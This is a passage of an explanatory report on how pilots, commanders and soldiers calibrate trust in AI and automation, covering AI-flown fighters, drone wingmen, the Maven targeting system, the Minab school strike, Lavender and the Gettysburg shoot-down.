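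This definition is good for deciding who should fly, but it misses some errors. A pilot might win 60 of 100 fights and believe the software would win 95, when it would win only 70. Letting the software fly is still the right choice, so by this definition the pilot has made no error. But that pilot may well stop watching, and will be badly placed in the 30 fights the software does not win.

Like Chen and colleagues, Taylor accepts that a good display must sometimes lower the pilot's trust in the software.

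### Measuring reliance in the air

The University of Iowa laboratory extended this research to flight trials in the L-29, a two-seat jet trainer. *Automating Flight Control* explains that the AI generated control inputs and a safety pilot carried them out, while sensors recorded the other pilot's physical responses. Using a safety pilot was a sensible precaution, but a participant who knew that a human was at the controls may have worried less. DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes a related project at the Air Force Test Pilot School, Have Fortitude, which used L-29s to support ACE's work on trust.

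Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, put nine pilots through nine combat scenarios in live flight. Each pilot did a mission-management task while monitoring software that controlled the aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers looked for signs of trust they could measure during the flight: whether the pilot disengaged the software, how much the pilot cross-checked it, and the pilot's mental workload. They compared these signs with conventional trust ratings.

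In 2026 USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, reported on 17 military aviators who completed four trials of a simulated multitasking exercise with automation. The trust they said they had in the automation was not enough to predict how they used it. The exercise did not involve learned flight software, but the result fits Skitka's finding that students underrated their aid and followed it anyway.

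Behaviour is also hard to interpret. A pilot who glances at the dogfight only twice in a minute is being reasonable if the software is flying well and has done so in a hundred similar fights, but negligent if the aircraft is drifting towards the ground. Eye tracking alone can't distinguish these cases because it records two glances in both. Highland and colleagues acknowledged this gap and left it to future work to classify the trust they had measured as appropriate, too high or too low.

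It also matters when the pilot looks. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) set out to find which phases of a fight raise a pilot's workload while AI is flying. The possible causes included the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions, the pilot's other tasks and the information on the display. If workload peaks as the aircraft close in, the pilot will have the least attention to spare when a software mistake would be hardest to recover from.

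Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system meant to calibrate how much attention pilots give to the flying. Participants did combat-related tasks during live manoeuvres, with and without the system. With it, they performed better overall, reported more trust and had a lower workload. DARPA partly funded the study through ACE.

This is the programme's most encouraging published result on pilots' attention, but the researchers only simulated the software's control of the aircraft, with no learned policy flying. The study is fairly good evidence that a pilot can do other work while someone or something else manoeuvres the jet. It is weaker evidence that the pilot would notice if a learned policy started making bad decisions.

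### The X-62A

ACE's developers later loaded their software into the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified so that other software can fly it. The X-62A flew several sorties against simulated opponents using simulated weapons, and in September 2023 it flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. In April 2024, DARPA announced that the pilots in the X-62A could switch the AI off but had not needed to during the dogfights.

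DARPA's account suggests that the software flew well, but it is weaker evidence that the pilots understood what it was doing. A safety pilot who never intervenes may have followed every manoeuvre and agreed with it, or may have had no clear idea what was coming but seen nothing alarming enough to stop. A published count of interventions can't distinguish between these cases. Researchers would need to ask the pilots during the flight what they expected next, as they did with the squad robot.

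Safety pilots can feel what the aircraft is doing, but they have very little time to react. If two fighters approach head-on at 450 knots each, a gap of 3,000 feet closes in about two seconds. A pilot who waits until the software is clearly wrong may be too late, so in practice the pilot has to decide beforehand what counts as too close or too low and take over at that point, whatever the software may be about to do.

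*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, reports that the X-62A had not used real-world sensors or flown in contested environments, against uncooperative adversaries or on missions other than air-to-air combat. Two further programmes were to take on harder conditions. DARPA's AI Reinforcements would study several aircraft working with incomplete and uncertain information, and the Air Force's VENOM would use operationally configured F-16s as test aircraft.

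In the AlphaDogfight simulator, the software always had the opponent's position. With a real radar, it may lose the opponent or track the wrong aircraft, and a well-flown turn towards the wrong aircraft looks purposeful from the cockpit. A pilot would then need to know the software's estimate of its surroundings at least as much as its planned actions.

In a more recent project, Have Remy, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin used the X-62A to practise evading missiles. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* describes how the developers trained the software in randomised simulations and chose the best versions for flight at Edwards Air Force Base. Pilots took the aircraft up and used a tablet to hand control to the AI, which manoeuvred against simulated missiles while the pilots stood by to take over. Test Pilot School students helped shape the training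 and gave feedback.

A pilot who has just handed over control on the tablet knows that the software is flying, an advantage the crew of Lion Air flight 610 never had with MCAS. But the tablet does not help the pilot judge what the software does next. For example, a pilot trained to evade missiles may see the AI turn later than the pilot would. The AI may have found better timing, or it may have trained against a simulated missile that was slower than this one.

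Taking over also has little consequence in a test. If a pilot loses patience and does so, the simulated missile "hits" and everyone tries again. In combat, taking over could lose the aircraft, and so could leaving a faulty policy in control. Pilots may therefore be much more or much less willing to take over in war than they were over Edwards, and it is hard to say which.

### Where the learned software sits

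How much a pilot can see depends partly on where the designers put the learned software. In a project called ECHOS, Lockheed and the Iowa laboratory tested an arrangement that is easier for pilots to understand. According to Defense and Munitions, AI gave L-29 pilots instructions as headings, altitudes and speeds, and the pilots could stop following them. A pilot can recognize that an instruction to descend to 2,000 feet over a 3,000-foot hill is unsafe without understanding the neural network that produced it.

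In later tests, pilots no longer carried out the AI's commands by hand. Defense and Munitions' *Skunk Works demonstrates airborne battle management of AI controlled aircraft* reports that AI sent commands directly to the L-29s' autopilots while a human battle manager oversaw it. The AI must still give an autopilot commands it can follow, so designers could show these on a screen before the aircraft acts on them. They would give up some of the fine control that helped Lockheed's dogfighting software win, but for most of a mission that seems a small loss in exchange for commands a human can check.

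These accounts come from the developer, and some of the claims are hard to use as evidence. Inside Defense quotes Lockheed as saying that its AI agent "appeared intentional and decisive in its actions" after two L-29 flights, with eight test cases in each. This describes how the flying looked to an observer. People readily see purpose in smooth, steady movement, and an agent flying steadily toward the wrong aircraft would look decisive too. To test the claim, Lockheed could have asked pilots to predict the aircraft's next move and counted how often they were right.

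Europe's best-known flights of this kind took place in 2025, when the German company Helsing put its Centaur software into a Saab Gripen E. The companies announced that they had completed three flights between 28 May and 3 June. The pilot handed control to Centaur, which manoeuvred for a fight beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. In the last flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D. A safety pilot was in the aircraft throughout.

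This company account of a successful demonstration supports the claim that the software can fly such an engagement, but it doesn't establish what the pilot could check. Beyond visual range, the pilot can't look out and see whether the software has identified the target correctly. A pilot who receives a cue to fire is in much the same position as the Patriot crew, and it is harder because the software has also set the aircraft's heading and its distance from the target. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* notes that fighting beyond visual range has gradually become the main form of air combat, so this arrangement is likely to matter more than the dogfight that ACE began with.

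### Commanding drone wingmen

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are drones that will fly with crewed fighters. ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI* reports that Anduril and General Atomics won contracts in June 2026 to build them, and that the Air Force wants more than 150 by the end of the decade. It expects their AI software to let one pilot manage several aircraft.

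A fighter pilot assigns a drone its task, and the drone's software controls the flying. In an industry demonstration in October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to command an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone. A tablet is quick to install in an existing fighter, but the pilot has to look down at another screen and may not be able to use it in a hard turn.

Pilots of these teams lose the physical cues that safety pilots have. They cannot feel a wingman turn, and it may be too far away to see. If a pilot sends two drones to search an area and one turns back early, it might be low on fuel, avoiding a threat the pilot has not seen, or following an old order because its data link has dropped. The right response differs in each case, so the pilot needs to tell them apart without searching through menus. A status line showing the drone's task, the reason for any departure from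 it and the age of its last message would give the pilot most of the information needed.

Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot working at the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, raised the workload problem before the programme had chosen an aircraft. *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (Losey, 2022) summarises her recommendations that designers involve operators early, avoid overwhelming the pilot, and make sure pilots can keep control of the drones when a battle changes quickly. Penney thought the drones' effectiveness would depend more on how well they teamed with humans than on their weapons and sensors.

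The last two of her demands conflict. A pilot who has to approve or correct a drone more often keeps more control but has less time to fly the fighter. Giving the drone a task and a few firm limits in advance, such as an area it may not leave, would reduce the conflict. The pilot would then exercise much of their control through choices made before anything went wrong, as with the F-16's automatic ground avoidance.

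Researchers from the US Air Force, Leidos and Booz Allen Hamilton studied how pilots judge several drones at once. They included Joseph Lyons, who had also studied F-16 pilots' trust in ground avoidance. The team looked at the "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable machine lowers people's trust in the whole group. Nordot's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports that thirteen experienced fighter pilots used an immersive cockpit simulator. According to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, the pilots could distinguish the reliable drones from the unreliable ones, which suggests that one unreliable drone does not necessarily lower a pilot's trust in the others.

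This result was useful for a fleet whose drones fail independently, but learned software complicates it. If one of four drones flies badly because its sensor is damaged, the pilot should keep using the other three. But if all four run the same policy and one flies badly because the policy cannot handle low cloud, the others will probably do the same when they reach the cloud. The pilot would then be right to trust the whole group less. Pilots can tell these cases apart only if they are told why the first drone failed, and with a learned policy the engineers may not know until after the flight.

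Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary who flew in the X-62A in 2024, thinks simulations and exercises will be key to building trust between operators and the drones (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). This is sensible, but developers train these policies in simulators, so a pilot who practises only in a similar simulator will see the software under the conditions it handles best. Live exercises, with bad weather and opponents trying to confuse the drones, would give pilots a better idea of when the software fails.

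Senior officers often describe the goal as more trust. In *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, an Air & Space Forces Association panel, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey said he wanted "high trust human machine teams". Colonel Timothy Helfrich expected crewed and uncrewed aircraft to be flying together in large exercises, and operationally, within five years. But a pilot who finishes an exercise trusting a particular drone less in cloud has also learned something useful, and a programme that measures success by rising trust would count that as a failure.

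### An assistant that reads the manual

Some cockpit AI advises pilots rather than flying the aircraft. Stanford University's Intelligent Systems Laboratory developed an assistant that helps pilots diagnose faults, and tested it with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. FlightGlobal describes it as iPad software that works like an advanced search function. It looks through technical manuals and emergency procedures and returns guidance within seconds, when a pilot would otherwise be flipping through checklists.

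The researchers used a flight simulator for rare and complicated emergencies, including chains of failures too dangerous to create in the air. In a separate trial, 24 test pilot students flew a Learjet 25 through safety scenarios with and without the assistant, so that the researchers could measure its effect on their workload, decisions and ability to diagnose ambiguous failures. In early 2026 the researchers were still analysing the results and planned to publish them in an academic paper. Mykel Kochenderfer, who leads the laboratory, said that such systems would ultimately "make flying safer for everyone", but the trial had yet to support that hope.

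The comparison is well designed because the same students flew in both conditions, so the results won't depend on one group having better pilots. If the assistant always found the right page, the trial can show how much time it saves, but not whether pilots would catch a mistake.

A pilot can check this assistant more easily than a flight policy, at least if it shows the page its advice came from. The pilot can then read the procedure and see whether the symptoms match. But in an emergency, pilots use the assistant because they have no time to read the manual. Test pilots, whose job includes investigating odd aircraft behaviour, may also question its answers more readily than a tired transport crew would.

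### Airmen and AI in September 2026

By September 2026, discussion of trust had spread well beyond flight software. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the Air Force's plans depended on leaders and operators becoming comfortable with AI agents, which would take new doctrine, training and permissions. Permissions deserve as much attention as doctrine and training, because even a pilot who fully understands a drone needs to know whether they may let it attack without first asking for approval, and whom to ask if they may not.

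Kendall was more impatient. Stassis (2026), in *'Let the AI do it'*, quoted him in July comparing machines with human operators and favoring the machines. The AlphaDogfight results give him some support, since software beat an expert pilot at a task that pilots spend years learning. But the contest was narrow and provided perfect information, and deciding whether to leave software in control is hardest when the information is poor.

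Company executives made a similar case for weapons on the ground. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) covered a panel on defence against drones at an Air Force conference on 14 September. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes directed-energy weapons, said that an airman with only seconds to respond must be able to trust the system. He said the challenge was building trust in something that was "physics fact". He expected humans to be "in the loop" at first, and eventually to start the process and then stand outside it.

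Hiatt was talking mainly about whether the weapon would bring a drone down. Test firings can settle that, but not whether the software has picked out a hostile drone or a friendly one coming home. An airman outside the loop would have to trust the software to get that right.

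## AI labels and recommendations on networked command screens, 2017 to 2026

An airman who relies on software to tell hostile drones from friendly ones has only one system to judge, but in a headquarters a target may pass through several programs and half a dozen offices before an officer approves it. Some of the evidence tends to be lost at each stage. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, a map-based command screen that Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. Maven uses machine-learning software to label objects in images and answer questions in plain English. It also relies on databases that people maintain, which can mislead users just as badly.

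### One truck, from the camera to the commander

Much of what the public knows about how Maven works comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It draws on public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In the following example, the truck and its scores are invented, but the main functions are Maven's.

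A drone films a truck parked under some trees. Anyone watching the video can see that the sun is low, the picture is slightly blurred, and a branch hides the back of the truck.

When a computer-vision model detects a truck, Maven draws a yellow box around it with a label such as "launcher". The model may have scored "launcher" at 0.62 and "fuel tanker" at 0.31, but the label doesn't show the close second choice or how well the model performs on half-hidden vehicles at dusk. Maven lets users validate labels, and this is the best time to check them because the picture and the label are side by side. Once an analyst has confirmed a label, later users may have no way to tell whether the analyst studied the image for three minutes or three seconds.

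Maven then combines the detection with other data. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had 179 data sources feeding its version in 2024. If one of them recorded somebody using a military radio a mile from the truck an hour before the drone arrived, the symbol may now seem to have two sources, like the fused track in the shared air picture, with the differences in time and place no longer shown. If the second source is another model that examined the same video, the two are hardly separate.

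Combining data saves a great deal of work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Some of them worked from printouts from terminals in different places, so they at least knew that the data came from separate machines.

Next, the staff have to process the truck as a target. In the usual American procedure, as Defense One (2026) describes it, intelligence officers build a database of possible targets and a "no strike" list of buildings such as schools. A weapons specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, and planning and operations staff turn the results into orders. Each office has some reason to treat the previous one's work as settled. The weapons specialist needs to know what would destroy a launcher, and may never check whether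 the truck is one. Maven can also rank the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. Those figures may be accurate to the minute, which could make the whole entry look more certain than the truck's identification as a launcher is.

The commander sees a symbol, a name and a recommended weapon. The branch, the 0.31 score for "fuel tanker" and the age of the radio call are several clicks away, if they were stored. A better screen would keep the original picture and the time it was taken beside the entry, show who or what applied the label, and mark reports that came from the same sensor. The commander would not have to read all of this for every target, but one who had heard that fuel tankers were using that road could check in a few seconds whether anyone had considered that possibility.

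### When a 95 per cent detector is right one time in six

A confidence figure can mislead even when it reaches the commander unchanged. Suppose a developer describes a launcher detector as 95 per cent accurate, meaning it marks 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly marks 5 per cent of other vehicles. Suppose also that one vehicle in 100 is a launcher in the area where the drone is flying.

The drone films 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. The detector marks 95 of the launchers and 495 of the 9,900 harmless vehicles, so only 95 of the 590 marks on the screen are right, or about 16 per cent. A commander who assumes that a mark is 95 per cent likely to be right would overestimate its reliability, because about five in six marks are wrong.

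The result depends heavily on how common launchers are. If *b* is the share of vehicles that are launchers, the share of marks that are right is:

0.95*b* ÷ (0.95*b* + 0.05(1 − *b*))

| Launchers among the vehicles | Marks that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |

The bottom row shows how an honest developer could mislead a commander. If the test set holds equal numbers of launchers and ordinary trucks, 95 per cent of the marks in the test will be right. The developer then supplies that figure with the software, but it no longer holds where the commander uses it, because nearly every vehicle there is an ordinary truck.

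The detector is still useful for deciding where an analyst should look, though its output is far too weak for deciding where to fire. Only five of the 9,410 vehicles it leaves unmarked are launchers, so an analyst can set those vehicles aside and examine the 590 it marked.

A second sensor helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a radar has the same error rates as the camera but errs independently of it. It would mark about 90 of the 95 launchers and 25 of the 495 other vehicles that the camera marked, so a vehicle marked by both would be a launcher about 78 per cent of the time. But if the second mark comes from a model that makes the same mistakes on the same video, the figure stays at 16 per cent, and a symbol that reads "two sources" would look the same to the operator in both cases.

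Engineers also choose how strict a detector is. A stricter setting might mark 80 per cent of launchers and only 1 per cent of everything else. In that case 45 per cent of marks would be right, but the detector would miss 20 launchers in every 100 instead of five. A commander protecting a city from rockets and one searching for launchers in a crowded suburb might reasonably want different settings, and neither can tell from a yellow box which setting is in use.

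To judge how likely a mark is to be a real launcher, a user needs to know how often the detector marks real launchers, how often it marks other vehicles in similar conditions, and roughly how common launchers are in the area. That last figure comes from intelligence, not the image, and changes whenever the enemy moves. A plain count might be easier to use than three percentages, such as "analysts later confirmed ten of the last 60 marks on this road." Analysts would still need a way to confirm the marks, such as a clearer picture from another angle.

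### From a vehicle in Barisha to patterns in words

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew the next year after its employees protested. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that US forces were using the project's image models in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017. The investigation, for the monitoring group Airwars, relies partly on Manson's book.

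Shabibi describes a 2019 strike during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike on it. The strike killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm.

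The model correctly detected a vehicle. Nothing in Shabibi's account suggests that it could identify who was inside, so the commander had to judge that from the vehicle's position and behaviour in the middle of a raid. A more accurate detector would not have helped with that judgement. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, and the article's title links Maven's introduction to an increase. But the number of strikes that Maven helped with is still secret, so it is hard to say how much of any increase the software caused.

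Speed is better documented. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, about 20 Maven users in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had drawn on more than 2,000 people, in exercises in 2023 and 2024. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour. The exercises support the claim about speed much better than the claim about rigour, because the number of targets a team can process does not show how many of them were wrong.

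Maven has since added large language models, which generate text and can answer an analyst's questions. A former technical chief of the programme told Manson that they can process thousands of image detections and find patterns over time. This could be very useful, but the base-rate problem remains. If 495 of 590 launcher marks are wrong, a model might generate a report that launchers gather at a crossroads where fuel tankers stop. An analyst reading that report no longer sees the yellow boxes and may not think to open the pictures.

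The language model may also change. CSIS reports that Maven's language functions have run on Anthropic's Claude. In 2026, during a dispute over limits on military use of the model, President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from it within six months. Analysts who had learned where one model tends to go wrong would have to learn this again for its successor, even though the screen might look the same.

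### What officials and reporters say about the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video that AI tools were helping his staff sift data in seconds and that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. DefenseScoop pointed out that he did not name any system. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* notes that Maven does not appear on Central Command's fact sheets about the campaign, and Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed.

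Sources told the Washington Post, as quoted in the Examiner, that Maven, working with Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

These accounts are compatible with Cooper's, since software can suggest a target and a person can still make the final decision. The value of that decision depends on how long the person had and what the screen showed, and Cooper's statement covers neither. Some caution about the press reports is also reasonable, because Wood and colleagues observe that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without examining it.

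The pace of the strikes is weak evidence of how long anyone spent checking each target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but staff could have reviewed many of them before the war, and several people could have worked at once. Al-Monitor cites an estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, when the prepared list would presumably have been running low. Reviewing new targets at that rate would put much more pressure on staff than the opening night did.

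By November, O'Connor (2026) was reporting in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that former officials thought the systems had largely worked as programmed but that people might be unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, thought that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory, a criticism that would apply even if every label on the screen had been correct.

### The school at Minab

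On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation. Most of the detail comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg report based on accounts from current and former officials. Other outlets have summarised that report.

According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted buildings a year later. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a different system from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

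Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing pointed to a failure in its software.

If the officials are right, the staff believed Maven had a function that it lacked, whereas the Lion Air pilots did not know about MCAS, a function their aircraft did have. The staff's error would also be automation bias, because a target with no warning beside it may have looked as if the software had checked it.

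People had also lost other chances to catch the mistake. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* says that Maven helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had suffered staff cuts, reviewed the site. A reviewer with an hour might have looked up a recent photograph. It is therefore hard to say how much blame belongs to trust in the software and how much to haste, which would have been dangerous with paper files too. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the reporting does not show an AI system deciding to attack the school.

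The officials' accounts are anonymous, and both they and Palantir have an interest in who is blamed. But even Palantir's defence supports the view that users needed to know what Maven had not checked. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. For this target, the most helpful prompt would have shown the date of the latest image and the date when a person last confirmed the site's use, and stated that the software had not compared the two.

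Palantir has since added tools that search the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and reasons to rule it out. The tools have already found some anomalies, according to a source in the Bloomberg report. The lack of a warning is now better evidence that the intelligence is sound, but users will need to know how many bad entries the tools miss. Staff who expected Maven to catch old intelligence before it had these tools may now check even less themselves.

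### Labelling intelligence that software made

One partial remedy is to mark AI-made intelligence before it reaches a targeting screen. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, took over production of Maven's computer-vision models in 2022. In 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency was already circulating some intelligence that no person had worked on, using a template for machine-generated products.

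Readers can learn from a mark of this kind that AI was used, but not how old the image is or how often the model mistakes a tanker for a launcher. If a model counts the vehicles at a depot and an analyst corrects two of its 40 labels, marking the whole product either "AI-made" or "human-made" would also mislead someone. Marking the individual labels would be more useful.

The mark also has to stay with the data when people copy it. A heading on a report does not carry over when somebody copies a set of coordinates into a target database. In Maven, the information would have to stay attached to the symbol, so that a commander who taps on a launcher learns that a model applied the label and whether a person has looked at it since.

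### Six thousand plans in an hour

Most Maven users check whether a label is right. The US Air Force has also tried software that proposes whole courses of action, in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). ExecutiveGov reports that in 2025 two companies' AI systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems within an hour.

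The team behind DASH also gave software the narrower task that year of choosing the aircraft and weapons for a particular target. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an algorithm produced a plan in ten seconds, compared with 16 minutes for a person. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team, said that some of the algorithm's plans would not have worked, such as those that proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. He gave no error rate for the software or the human planners, so the figures compare only their speed. Human planners make mistakes too, and the software could turn out to make fewer.

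Nobody could have checked all 6,000 solutions. There were 300 for each problem, and at ten seconds each an officer would need 50 minutes to read them, three times as long as a person took to write one plan. In practice the officer would read only the few at the top of the list. The software's ranking method would then matter more than the number of plans, because the officer would not read a good plan in 40th place.

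An experienced planner would probably notice a plan that used an infrared weapon in cloud, but would find it much harder to notice that a plan failed to account for something the screen doesn't mention, such as a tanker aircraft that went out of service that morning. A display could list the factors the software had checked and mark others, such as weather or tanker availability, as unchecked. It could also group near-identical plans, reducing 300 options to perhaps five real choices.

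Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle-network programmes, favoured limiting AI at first to narrow uses in which operators still have a fairly good idea of what the answer should look like. This is sound advice for choosing between two aircraft, but it becomes harder to follow as the software takes on problems too large for a person to estimate the answer, where the extra speed would also be most useful. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, said the next experiment would have the machines help show the risks and possible losses of each plan. The officer would then depend on the software for both the plan and the warnings about it.

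### Lavender and the 20-second check

The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system, centres on how long a human check takes. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Abraham described it as software that had learned to rate people by how closely they resembled known militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, even though an early check of several hundred names had found about one in ten to be wrong.

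The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether a person was a militant. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it was lawful.

The two accounts conflict on what the software did, but less on the checks, because an army can require an independent examination and its officers can still rush through it in 20 seconds. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and the military was defending its own conduct. A log of how long reviewers kept each file open and which documents they read would be better evidence than either account.

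The reported 90 per cent, unlike the launcher detector's 95 per cent, is the share of marks that were right, so it already accounts for how rare militants are in the population. It would still mean about 3,700 wrong names among 37,000, and more if officers lowered the threshold to get a longer list. Confirming that a target was male would remove the women from those 3,700 but leave nearly every man. To do better, a reviewer would need the reasons behind a rating and time to look for evidence against them. Israeli experiments with replica targeting software have tested more directly whether such reasons help.

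### What the crew of the *Gettysburg* could see

Networked screens can also hide faults that have nothing to do with AI. On the night of 21 December 2024 (GMT), the US cruiser *Gettysburg* was defending the carrier *Harry S. Truman* against Houthi missiles and drones in the Red Sea. Its crew mistook two returning F/A-18s for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

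The *Gettysburg* had been having trouble with its IFF equipment for some time. The Navy's investigation, quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, describes what the crew saw. Old IFF replies stayed on the screen, and replies in the encrypted Mode 5 did not appear. IFF data did not match the tracks from a network that shares radar measurements between ships and aircraft, and some tracks spiralled.

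A missing reply is much more dangerous than a spiralling track, which is obviously wrong, because a missing reply looks like an ordinary aircraft that has not answered. The Patriot crew of 2003 faced the same ambiguity when the Tornado did not reply. A display could reduce this ambiguity by using different symbols for "no reply" and "receiver not working", provided the ship can detect that its receiver has failed.

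The crew on duty didn't know about the fault. According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch had changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators saw them as unknown contacts. Link 16, the data link that normally carries aircraft positions and identities, was also unreliable. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that it had failed for about three hours earlier that evening. Investigators blamed distractions on watch and an "expectation and false belief" that the link and the IFF were working.

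The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter, and the radar aircraft overhead was having problems. The investigators still held that the captain's decision was wrong given the information available to him, and that his team had failed to help him regain a clear picture. Some of the right information was on another ship, where a legal officer with the carrier's strike group noticed that the screen now showed friendly, blue tracks in place of a cruise missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

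There is no sign that AI played a part in the shoot-down. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes it to too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. TWZ adds that there were faults in the code of Aegis, the same programmed combat system that the *Vincennes* carried. These faults could also have misled a learned classifier. If it had taken its data from the same IFF receiver, it would have treated the missing replies as evidence about the jets.

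Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the Navy released its report. He wrote that the ship's software had been delaying three kinds of message that could have identified the jet, and that nobody had told the crew about these defects. He also wrote that one operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck in the system. He doesn't name his sources, though the investigation mentions faults in the IFF and in Link 16's position messages. If he is right, the operator may well have believed that the captain already knew.

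The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million fixing defects in Aegis. It also found the IFF problem on ships other than cruisers, so other crews had been reading the same kind of display.

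## Experiments on when soldiers follow AI advice, 2022 to 2026

Reports from a war can show that an officer approved a target that software had recommended, but not whether the officer would have approved it if an analyst had recommended it. Experimenters can test this by showing two groups of people the same target and changing only the source of the advice.

Since 2022, researchers have tested when civilians, cadets and military personnel follow AI advice. The two aircraft-identification surveys described first used no machine-learning software. The researchers supplied the advice and told participants that an AI algorithm had produced it, so the results show how people treat advice labelled as AI-generated.

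### A test on 9,000 civilians

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how people's knowledge of AI affects their reliance on it. They expected that people who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, and that people who knew a little would rely on it too much, because beginners in many fields overrate their own understanding. They expected people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as it deserved.

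The experiment involved 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the UK and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only city dwellers. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times, with no time limit and immediate feedback, and then did ten timed rounds.

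In a typical round, a participant might study a partly hidden aircraft for a few seconds and answer "friendly". The participant would then read that an AI algorithm had identified it as an enemy, see a reminder of the first answer and give a final one. In other rounds, the advice came from a human analyst. In about one round in nine, participants read that their team could not reach them, and the first answer became final.

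The results broadly followed the curve. People with the least AI background were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the results.

If the same is true of soldiers, a one-hour introduction to AI could make operators worse at using it, and only longer training would make them better. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in how much they knew, and did not train anyone. Those people probably differed in many other ways, so it is uncertain whether a course would change how one person uses AI in the same way.

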